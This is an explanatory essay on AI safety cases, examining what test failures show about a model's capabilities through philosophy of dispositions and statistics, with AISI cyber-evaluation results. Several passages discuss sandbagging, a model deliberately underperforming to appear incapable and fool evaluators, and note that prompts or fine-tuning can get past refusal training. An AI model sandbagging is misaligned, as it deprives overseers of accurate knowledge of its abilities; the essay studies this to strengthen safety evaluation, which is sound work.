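# Dispositional Capability and Demonstrated Performance in AI Safety Cases

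## What a safety case is and what an inability argument claims

A safety case is a document in which an organisation argues, step by step and from evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Organisations in nuclear power, aviation and defence have written safety cases for decades, and developers of the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, began to adopt the practice around 2024. A safety case for an AI model often relies on the claim that the model cannot do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. "Cannot" may mean that the model failed at the task in particular tests, which is a claim about its demonstrated performance, or that it would also fail if someone asked it to do the task under other conditions, which is a claim about its capability. Evidence that establishes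 the first claim may not establish the second.

The practice began in Britain. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had previously meant following specific rules of product design. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, since a company could follow every rule without examining whether its system as a whole was safe. With a safety case, reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and the company has to convince them otherwise. According to *Safety cases*, the guide that the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors, the organisation responsible for the plant owns the case and is also its main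 user.

Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective, and that critics think they can give false assurance. The practice is also very new among AI developers. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those of aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

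### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. One of the paper's examples is that a model cannot perform some harmful capability. Evidence is an artefact that establishes a fact people can trust, such as test results. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

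The argument is easy to leave out of a safety case because a table of test results already looks like a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, found this omission in a published safety case framework for AI. In that framework, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rested directly on the evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence was enough.

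Every claim in a safety case also has a scope. The widely used definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* ends by requiring that the system be "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". A lorry may be safe on a road and unsafe on a hillside, so a reviewer cannot check a claim that it is simply "safe". A chatbot's environment is harder to specify, since millions of people may use it for whatever they like. Buhl and colleagues sketch how a developer might still do so for a model available to anyone with a free online account. The developer's objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The case allows for some further training and for a year of expected improvements in the prompts and software that people put around the model. If real improvements exceed that allowance, the case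 lapses and the developer has to write another. A claim about a model therefore expires eventually even if nobody changes the model, because the tools around it keep getting better. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not say that such a case would be sound.

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in the case. Safety engineers look for defeaters to guard against their own wish to see the case succeed. Under Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases that the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby published in 2021, the authors must deal with every defeater they find. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) states that a case is incomplete and its top claim has no support until the authors have either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.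 How demanding this standard is in practice depends on how hard the authors look for defeaters.

### Four families of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might make for an AI system's safety into four families. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. In a control argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm given the restrictions around it, such as monitoring or isolation from the internet. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause the harm but claims that it would not, because it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, which is meant for future use, the developer relies on the judgment of AI advisors that have proved at least as credible as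 human experts.

Clymer and colleagues explain the scheme with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service says it is safe (deference). They expected developers to move through these arguments in roughly that order as AI systems grew more powerful.

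Trustworthiness depends on propensity, meaning how likely the system is to attempt something, not whether it would succeed. Inability and control both depend on what the system could achieve if it, or its user, tried. Clymer and colleagues build the control argument by applying the inability argument to the control measures, so the developer has to show that neither users nor the AI can get past them. A developer that gives up on inability and turns to control therefore still has to show that a model cannot do something, but that something is now getting past the safeguards instead of causing the harm.

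### The inability argument step by step

The inability argument starts from a harm and works towards something a developer can test. Clymer and colleagues' version runs roughly as follows.

1. The developer names the harm that it wants to rule out.
2. A red team, which is a group of people whose job is to think like an attacker, lists the strategies by which a user or the AI system could bring the harm about. These strategies show which capabilities the harm requires.
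3. The red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous activity. It has to choose them so that a model that fails the tasks could not carry out the strategies either.
4. The developer trains the model on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks, tests it, and finds that it still fails.
5. The developer concludes that the model lacks the capabilities, and hence that it cannot cause the harm.

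In one of their examples, an AI system acquires destructive power on its own by copying itself across the internet and earning money until it has large financial resources. The proxy task is to open an account, without help, on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The example is deliberately simple and clearly shows the weak point of step 3. A model that fails to open the account has failed at one way of starting to earn money, so somebody still has to argue that the other ways are at least as hard.

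Getting from the failed test in step 4 to the conclusion in step 5 requires further premises. Training on demonstrations must reliably bring out what the model can do. The model must not gain the capability while it is in use, either by learning or because somebody modifies it. And the red team must be about as good at finding harmful strategies as the people or AI systems that would pursue them in earnest. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that these premises are hard to establish. For example, they say that the assumptions behind using training to draw out a capability are not yet well understood, and that a red team will probably miss the best supporting software for any given task.

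It is harder to show that a model lacks a capability than to show that it has one. A developer can demonstrate a capability by having the model perform the tasks, but to demonstrate its absence, the developer has to explain why the model's failure on those tasks doesn't just mean that the test failed to elicit the capability. Better prompts can raise a model's results a great deal, and a sufficiently advanced model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

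Clymer and colleagues propose establishing a safety margin by also testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model can manage only much easier versions, a modest error in the testing or a modest improvement in tools would not change the conclusion. They think the argument can be very strong when the margin is wide. They give GPT-2, an OpenAI model that was already old by 2024, as an example of a system that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they rate the argument's scalability as weak, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too.

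That rating has held up well so far. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues could still write that current systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes in any environment where they might plausibly end up. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that an incident that July involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated computing environment) alone to contain highly capable models. A developer that worries whether its containment will hold is no longer arguing that the model is too weak to pose that particular danger. Developers can still make inability arguments for particular harms and for weaker models, but with a smaller safety margin than before.

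### Fifty failed attempts

Suppose a developer gives its new model the task of breaking into a practice network and reading a file on a protected server. The model has a standard set of tools and a fixed computing budget for each attempt. It fails all 50 attempts. The developer then writes in its safety case, "The model cannot do this task."

A reader may take the sentence as shorthand for the test log, which records 50 attempts under these conditions and no successes. The sentence then describes performance, and it is about as secure as anything in the document. It covers only one practice network and one set of tools, on the days of the test.

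The reader may instead take the sentence as a claim about what the model would do for a determined user with better tools than the testers had and months to spend rather than hours. On this reading the sentence is about capability. The 50 failures are evidence for it but do not establish it. Even under the same conditions, a model that failed 50 times might occasionally succeed.

Defeaters bear differently on the two readings. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses a standard division into three types, according to whether the target is the evidence, the claim or the inference. Applied to the 50 attempts, it gives the following:

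| Type of defeater | Example | Effect on the performance reading | Effect on the capability reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining (the evidence is unreliable) | The practice server was offline during 12 of the attempts | Damages it: the log shows at most 38 real attempts | Weakens the support for it |
| Rebutting (the claim is false) | An outside team gets the same model through the task with its own tools | None: the 50 failures still happened | Refutes it |
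| Undercutting (the inference is faulty) | The testers stopped each attempt after an hour, while the model was still making progress | None | Removes most of the support for it, though the claim may still be true |

Undercutting needs particular attention because the conclusion no longer follows even though every line of the log is accurate and no new success has come to light. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard form for recording defeaters, lists a mismatch in scope between the evidence and the claim as one example of grounds for a defeater. A developer's case has this mismatch if it moves from "failed 50 times here" to "would fail for anyone" without an argument to justify the inference.

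The developer could avoid the problem by claiming only what the log records, but the log alone is little evidence of safety. Nobody comes to harm in a practice network, and an attacker need not stay within the testers' budget. The decision to release the model depends on interpreting the test results as evidence of what the model is capable of, so the developer has to defend some version of that interpretation. This requires premises about the attackers and their tools, each of which needs its own evidence.

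Engineers faced this question long before AI developers did, because a reactor's emergency pump must be able to run in an accident that nobody will cause just to test it. ONR therefore expects a safety case to demonstrate that the plant can deliver its safety functions in fault and accident conditions as well as in normal operation.

Unlike the engineer, who has to show that a wanted function is present, the AI developer has to show that a harmful one is absent. The engineer also designed the pump to do its job, and can use that design as evidence alongside the tests. Feakins and colleagues make this criticism of AI safety cases generally. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, whereas developers present an AI model as safe because they could not find anything wrong with it at the end.

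The criticism seems accurate, but it is harder to say what a developer should do about it where capabilities are concerned. Feakins and colleagues suggest changing how developers train a model so as to limit dangerous capabilities, which would at least give a safety case some support besides the model's failures on tests. But as Lee and colleagues point out, nobody writes an AI model's capabilities into it line by line, and developers discover them only after training. A developer can try to keep a harmful capability out, but it has no design document from which a reviewer could confirm that it succeeded, so it still has to rely on tests.

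## What it means for a system to have a capability

A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks, because "fragile" means that it would break if something struck it. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition. A capability is much the same, since a model may be able to do something that nobody has ever asked it to do. The philosophical debate about dispositions therefore helps clarify what a developer is claiming when it writes that a model "cannot" do a harmful task, and which test results would count against that claim.

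Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), made dispositions central to his account of mental life. According to Bertrand Russell's *What is mind?*, one of Ryle's favourite examples was the word "brittle". Calling glass brittle means that it would break in certain circumstances, not that it will break. Similarly, a man can be intelligent while he is asleep.

This idea leads to a short definition called the simple conditional analysis, which David Lewis (1997) rejects in *Finkish Dispositions* as "Simple indeed – but false". Under this definition, roughly, something is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent that stimulus. Testing would then be easy, because a model that failed a task when asked to do it would lack the capability by definition. Counterexamples persuaded Lewis that the analysis is false, and closely similar cases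 arise in AI testing.

### Masks, finks and mimics

A fragile glass packed in thick padding does not break when struck, but it is still fragile. The padding is a mask, meaning it leaves the disposition in place but blocks the process by which the blow would normally break the glass. An antidote masks a poison's toxicity in the same way.

Refusal training is a similar case in AI. Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, so a tester who asks one for hate speech will usually get a refusal. But Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, note that the right prompt gets around this training and that a little further training undoes it. The model could therefore write hate speech even when it refused to. The comparison is imperfect because padding sits outside the glass while refusal training changes the model itself, and philosophers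 disagree about whether a mask can be internal. A separate filter that blocks the model's harmful outputs is closer to the padding.

With a fink, the disposition itself disappears when someone tests for it. The philosopher C. B. Martin, who published the example in 1994, imagined a device that makes a live wire go dead the moment a conductor touches it. The wire is live as long as nobody touches it, but nobody who touched it would get a shock. Lewis points out that a fast enough circuit-breaker would have the same effect. An AI counterpart would be an online service that normally runs a strong model but sends any dangerous-looking question to a weaker one. Testers who ask dangerous questions would then measure only the weaker model.

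Sandbagging is closer to a mask, which hides an ability, than to a fink, which removes the ability when a test begins. A model's parameters (the numbers set by training) normally stay the same throughout a test, so the ability is still there even though it seems to vanish. Testers may therefore still find it if they can remove the mask.

Martin's device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live when someone touches it. The test then creates the disposition it appears to reveal. A test of an AI model could do this if the testers gave the model enough worked solutions for it to learn the skill during the test.

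A mimic produces the right response without the disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile still ends up broken when struck, because its distinctive sound brings a man who hates styrofoam, and he tears it apart. AI models often succeed in similar ways. Harding and Sharadin cite research which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of cause-and-effect questions, so its correct answers are weak evidence of how well it reasons about causes. They also cite work on BERT, an older language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using crude rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

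Masks and finks are the greater danger to an inability argument, because they can make a capable model look incapable. Mimics can make an incapable model look capable, but a developer should be slow to dismiss a success as mimicry when the task is harmful. Lewis observes that something has to break fairly directly to count as fragile, whereas people call HIV lethal even though it disables the body's defences and other infections kill the patient. Harmful capabilities are like lethality in that an indirect route to the result can still count. If a model recites a working recipe for a toxin from memory, the user has the recipe, whether or not the model could have worked it out.

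### Attempts to repair the definition

Lewis kept the conditional but added a requirement about the object's intrinsic properties. A fragile glass has some intrinsic property, such as its molecular structure, that would combine with a blow to cause breakage. In his analysis, an object has a disposition if it has an intrinsic property that would join with the stimulus to cause the response, if the stimulus occurred and the object kept the property for long enough. This deals with finks because the conditional covers only the case in which the property does not disappear.

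Lewis defends the focus on intrinsic properties with the story of a sorcerer who watches over one glass from a production line, ready to make it unbreakable the instant anyone strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of the others, so he concludes that it is just as fragile. The same reasoning applies to two copies of a model, one on the developer's servers behind a filter and the other on a thief's computer. They have the same parameters and therefore the same capabilities, although only one is easy to misuse.

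The revision doesn't help with masks, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), since a glass in padding keeps its molecular structure and still does not break when struck. Lewis answered by describing the stimulus more fully, so that the glass is disposed to break *when struck without padding*. Other philosophers use the same move to defend the simple analysis. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman instead proposed that an object has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the situations in which the stimulus occurs. According to *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021), no conditional account yet dealt satisfactorily with every counterexample. Friend, in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, develops an alternative intended to deal with masks and mimics, among other problems.

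A developer does not need a settled definition of capability. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) notes that a disposition may imply that some conditional is true even if no conditional defines the disposition, and a tester can look for evidence about that conditional. But the conditional must specify the circumstances, such as whether a filter is running, because they determine the scope of the developer's claim.

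### What a model would do if it "tried"

A blow is enough to break a fragile glass, but a good swimmer can stand beside a pool all day without swimming, so definitions of ability usually mention the person's will. G. E. Moore proposed in 1912 that a person can do something provided they would do it if they chose to. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, recounts how later philosophers mostly replaced "chose" with "tried", partly because people do many things without first choosing to.

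Harding and Sharadin apply this idea to AI models. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X were it to "try". To make this precise, they first have to say what the model is, what X is, and what it could mean for software to try.

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its parameters and its architecture (the structure of the network). These define a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. Everything else is part of the background conditions, including the software that splits text into tokens, the rule for choosing the next token from the scores, the wording of the prompt, and any filters or hidden instructions. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. As a guide, they propose that whatever stays fixed in every evaluation can count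 as part of the model, and whatever evaluators vary should count as background.

To define a capability, evaluators choose a set of queries and specify what counts as success on each. If the capability is adding two-digit numbers, one query is the pair 23 and 34, and success means producing 57. The query is distinct from the prompt because evaluators can present the same pair to the model in many different wordings, and the wording can greatly affect the result.

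In Harding and Sharadin's full definition, a model is able to do X if and only if there is at least one set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds on the queries where it tries to do X. It "tries" on a query when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. They don't mean that the model has intentions, and they say their definition doesn't depend on whether "trying" is the right word.

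They offer a behavioural test for it. The output should change when the evaluator alters something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the alteration doesn't matter. If a model answers 57 because it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?". Now suppose the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question. The answer is still correct, but only by coincidence, because the model is following the instruction and would still output 57 if the numbers changed.

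A model can also try and fail, for example by forgetting to carry a digit. The evaluation procedure depends on separating such failures from outputs where the model was doing something else:

1. The evaluators decide what counts as doing X and write many queries.
2. They choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts.
3. They run the queries under each set.
4. They discard every output that fails a test for trying, which they must have fixed in advance.
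5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under any one set of conditions, it is able to do X. If no set of conditions has this result, it is not.

Step 5 shows why an inability is harder to establish than an ability. Success under one set of conditions is enough to establish an ability, but evaluators can never try every set of conditions to rule one out.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the behavioural test has limits. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so evaluators can't find a change that should leave the output the same. Evaluators also can never tell from behaviour alone which explanation is best, and Harding and Sharadin suggest that researchers may have to examine the model's internals. This is a serious problem when a model sandbags. A model that worked out each sum and then deliberately added one would give answers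 that changed with the numbers but not with the wording. It would pass the test for trying and fail every query, and the evaluators would conclude that it could not add. A careful evaluator might notice that "adds correctly, then adds one" is a better explanation, but only when the error is this regular.

The word "reliably" is meant to exclude luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Given enough time, it would produce a correct answer to any question, but nobody would say that it could answer questions. They give no general figure for how often a model must succeed, and note that the threshold depends on the capability. For something like hate speech, people may be concerned if the model produces it in any situation at all.

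### Refusals, rare successes and borrowed tools

Suppose evaluators send a model 1,000 requests for a piece of harmful code. It refuses 980 times and makes 20 attempts, of which 15 work. Its success rate is 1.5% over all requests but 75% over its attempts. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the 75% rate is the one relevant to the model's ability, because a refusal isn't an attempt to write the code. They caution that the verdict becomes less reliable as evaluators discard more outputs, so 20 attempts are weak evidence. If the model had refused all 1,000 times, the evaluators would have learned nothing about whether it could write the code, and a developer would be wrong to count those refusals as failures in an inability argument.

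The account has difficulty with a model that would refuse no matter what anyone did. Such a model could never try, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers have known this problem since the 1960s. In Kittle's version, adapted from Keith Lehrer, a man has such a pathological aversion to red sweets that he cannot even try to take one. He would get a sweet if he tried, yet he seems unable to. Harding and Sharadin concede that people would want to say that perfect refusal training had removed the ability. They mention an amendment that requires the system to have some practically available action that would lead to success. A safety case can probably avoid the puzzle, because a developer that relies on a model never attempting something should make a trustworthiness argument instead.

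A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts isn't reliable under those conditions, and the one success might be luck. But suppose the true chance of success is one in 1,000 on every attempt, independently of the others. A user would then have a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, and a 95% chance in 3,000. If the user can easily make that many attempts and recognise a good one, the model and the user together succeed quite dependably at something the model does unreliably by itself. But the extra attempts may be worthless if the first failure alerts the defenders of a network.

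Jaster (2020) argues in *Agents' Abilities* that to have an ability is to succeed in a sufficient proportion of possible situations. She allows that abilities can come in degrees and that the standard for having one can depend on context. A developer who adopts this account in a safety case should state the proportion. "The model succeeds in fewer than one attempt in 1,000" is more useful than "the model cannot do it", provided the developer also states how many attempts an attacker could make.

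When a model succeeds by using a tool, it can be unclear which system has the capability. Suppose that a model fails at long multiplication by itself but always succeeds with a calculator. If the calculator is merely a background condition, then the model can multiply, because it does so reliably under some conditions. That seems too generous. Lewis describes a weak and peaceable man named Willie who is dangerous to mess with only because he has a very big brother, and Lewis says that the disposition belongs to the brother. Similarly, the ability to multiply belongs to the calculator. A model that writes and runs its own program to solve a problem is harder to judge, since it needs the tool but has done most of the difficult work. Evaluators could learn something by giving the same tool to a much weaker model and seeing whether it succeeds too.

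For safety purposes, it often doesn't matter whether the model or its tool gets the credit, because an attacker who gives the model a calculator gets the right answer either way. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating especially complex software around a model as creating a new model. *Capabilities* (2024), a paper on how to classify capabilities, makes a similar point with the Rafah border crossing, where only the combination of fences, gates and armed guards has the capability to stop people. If attackers could get hold of a tool, the developer should make its claim about the model and that tool together.

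### Drawing out an ability or teaching a new one

Suppose a model fails a task under every prompt the evaluators try, then succeeds after fine-tuning, a short period of further training. Did the fine-tuning reveal an ability or create one?

On Harding and Sharadin's account, fine-tuning strictly speaking produces a different model, because it changes the parameters. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and the original training. But they accept that fine-tuning can be indirect evidence about the original model. If fine-tuning takes very little computing compared with the original training, the original model probably already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computing needed could roughly measure how hard the ability is to draw out.

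Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish latent capabilities, which the right prompt or an intervention inside the model can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through training. Their experiments show that much can be latent. They recorded how internal activity differed between two versions of a small Qwen language model, one from before and one from after further training that improves its mathematics. They then adapted that difference to a larger Qwen model without the further training, and added it while the larger model was answering questions. The larger model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, with no change to its parameters. The version of the larger model with the further training scored 67.8%.

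This is good evidence that the larger model could do more mathematics than its ordinary answers showed. It is weaker evidence about tasks a model never manages, since this model was already solving most of the problems. The researchers found that the method's success depended on what a model had learned in its original training, which fits the idea that the method drew out an existing ability rather than adding one.

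The content of the fine-tuning examples matters as well as their number. If 100 examples show a model only how to format its answers, and it then answers new questions that require chemistry not found in the examples, it must have had that chemistry before fine-tuning. If the examples contain the chemistry, they may have taught it. In that case, as with Martin's dead wire, the test supplies what it was meant to detect. Many cases will fall in between, and there doesn't seem to be a sharp line.

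How much this vagueness matters depends on what access people have to the model. Once a developer has published the parameters, anyone with some skill and computing power can fine-tune the model, so the safety case has to cover what it could easily become as well as what it can already do. If users can only send prompts, a latent capability is much more of a concern than an absent one, because someone may find a prompt that brings it out. A developer building an inability argument can also avoid the question if the model still fails after competent fine-tuning, since that is evidence that the capability was neither latent nor easy to teach.

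### Capability and propensity

The refusing model above had a low propensity to write harmful code and a fairly high success rate when it did. Leaving aside lucky and accidental successes, the two combine by multiplication:

chance of success on a request = chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

In the example this is 2% × 75% = 1.5%. The score alone doesn't show which factor made it low. A model that attempted every request and succeeded at 1.5% of them would have the same score but pose a different problem.

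Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to explain what various techniques do. Refusal training mainly reduces how often a model tries. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt makes the model more likely to try the intended task. Asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success without changing how often it tries. They recommend also measuring and reporting propensity when people want to know how often a model will do something.

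A safety case needs to keep the two factors separate because an attacker affects them differently. Propensity depends on the model's prompts, which the attacker writes. The attacker needs only one prompt that works, so whether a model can succeed under any conditions is more informative here than its average performance under ordinary ones. Researchers don't all use the word "capability" in this way. Balasubramanian and colleagues define a capability by a model's average score across a range of questions and prompts, which is reasonable for comparing models. Under their definition, a model that succeeds only with one unusual prompt may lack a capability that it can have under Harding and Sharadin's.

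### Whose capability the claim is about

A model keeps its capabilities when a filter blocks its outputs. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that stops every harmful output of some kind, and conclude that the model keeps its general ability but lacks the ability in that deployment. People make the same distinction about each other. In an example Kittle discusses, an excellent swimmer tied to a chair watches a child drown. He still knows how to swim but cannot save the child while he is tied up. A developer may truthfully say that its filtered service cannot provide certain information, but that claim depends on the filter, so it belongs in a control argument.

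The capability of a person using a model is different again, and Harding and Sharadin leave it for other work. They note that inexperienced programmers might create malware with a model's help even if the model could not create it alone. The programmer may supply the step that the model gets wrong. Conversely, a model might give correct instructions for a laboratory procedure to someone who lacks the practical skill to follow them or cannot tell them from a plausible mistake.

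The same sentence, "it cannot do X", can therefore be about at least four systems:

| System | What testers should vary | What would take the claim out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Prompts and the other background conditions, with any filter off | Further training, which produces a different model |
| The model with tools | The same, plus any tools an attacker could obtain | A better tool |
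| The deployed service | Only what its users can control, which is often just the prompt | A change to the filter or to what users can control |
| A person using the service | The person's skill, time and other resources | More skilled people gaining access |

Evidence about one row does not automatically apply to another. A test of the model alone can miss what a person adds, and a study of novices using the filtered service provides little evidence about what a thief could do with the model's parameters. Many of the harms that worry developers would involve a person acting with a model's help, such as a novice making a biological weapon. For those harms, the relevant claim is about the person and the model together, and a test of the model alone supports it only when combined with an argument about what the person can contribute.

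## What a test result shows about a capability

A genuine success on a test shows that a model has a capability, but only under conditions like those of the test. A failure does not prove that the model lacks the capability, though it can be good evidence of inability if the test would probably have brought the capability out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states that a success sets a lower bound on what the model can do, but a failure does not set an upper bound.

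### What a success establishes

A guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer shows very little. Long tasks are much harder to complete by luck. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the objective is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

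In April 2026, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, on a new model from Anthropic. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3.

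Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10, so these results alone don't show that the newer version is better at this task. But they leave little doubt that both versions can do it. Even at a 7% success rate, an attacker who could keep trying would probably get into a network like this one before long, so a developer could no longer argue that the model is unable to attack such a network.

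AISI's simulation left out several things that make real networks harder to attack. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had gained access, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders in this kind of test. Until testers do that, a developer might still argue that its model cannot break into a well-defended network, but its safety margin would be smaller than it was before the model could break into an undefended one.

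A reported success can also be a scoring error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, offers a simple way to allow for this. Suppose a test wrongly reports success for 5% of models that lack the capability. A reported success that the testers can reproduce is then about 20 times as likely to come from a model that has the capability as from one that lacks it. This is strong evidence but not proof, and it weakens as the scoring becomes less reliable.

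### What fifty failures rule out

In the example from the first section, a developer's model failed all 50 of its attempts to break into a practice network. To see what this log shows, suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the outcome of one attempt has no effect on the others. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* attempts all fail is

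(1 − *p*)^*n*

A model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of failing 50 times in a row, which is the result in the developer's log.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the success rate. As *p* rises, 50 straight failures become less likely, and at some point they become too unlikely to be a comfortable explanation of the log. By convention, statisticians often draw the line at 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

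*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 attempts, the upper bound is about 5.8%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons who have not yet had a serious complication with a procedure. When the number of attempts, *n*, is above 30, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, which gives 6% here. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

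How reassuring a bound of 5.8% is depends on how many attempts a user can make:

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 50 test attempts all fail | Chance that a user succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 5% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 60.5% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 99.95% | 1.0% |

The log is compatible with every row of the table, so it doesn't show whether a persistent user would almost certainly succeed with the model or almost certainly fail.

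More testing helps, but the number of attempts needed quickly becomes large. Under the same assumptions, a developer who wants 95% confidence that a user has at most a 5% chance of success needs testers to make about 58 times as many attempts as the user will, and to fail every time. For a user with 1,000 attempts, that is more than 58,000 failures in a row. Testers might manage this when each attempt is a single short question, but hardly when each can use 100 million tokens. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions.

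The 95% figure means that if the true rate were above 5.8%, 50 failures in 50 attempts would occur less than 5% of the time. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 5.8%, which the developer could claim only with a view of how likely various rates were before the test. Nobody thinks that GPT-2, an old and weak OpenAI model, breaks into networks one time in twenty, but it would presumably also fail all 50 attempts and get the same 5.8% bound.

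*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that a 95% upper bound chosen out of caution may backfire when people use it in further calculations. Someone who took GPT-2's success rate to be 5.8% would conclude that a user with 1,000 attempts was nearly certain to succeed. The paper recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative" by combining the count with other evidence, which for an AI model might be its results on easier versions of the task. The 5.8% bound is best understood as what a developer can infer from the log without any other evidence.

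### Why real use breaks the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that the tasks and conditions in use match those in the test. These assumptions are often reasonable for Carter and Woolson's patients, since one patient's reaction to a drug doesn't normally change another's, but all three are doubtful for AI models.

Attempts in a test often resemble each other. Suppose the 50 attempts consisted of ten tries with each of five prompts. If a prompt is badly worded, all ten of its tries will probably fail for the same reason, so they contain less information than ten separate tries would. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of attempts by

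1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of attempts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 50 attempts are worth about 26 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 5.8% to roughly 11%. Kaur notes that putting the corrected number into the formula is only an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean log less informative.

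It can even be unclear what counts as an attempt. If an expert sends a model 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because they are steps in a single campaign. Kaur also points to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older chatbot, which reports harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so a reader can't work out how often a user would have received one.

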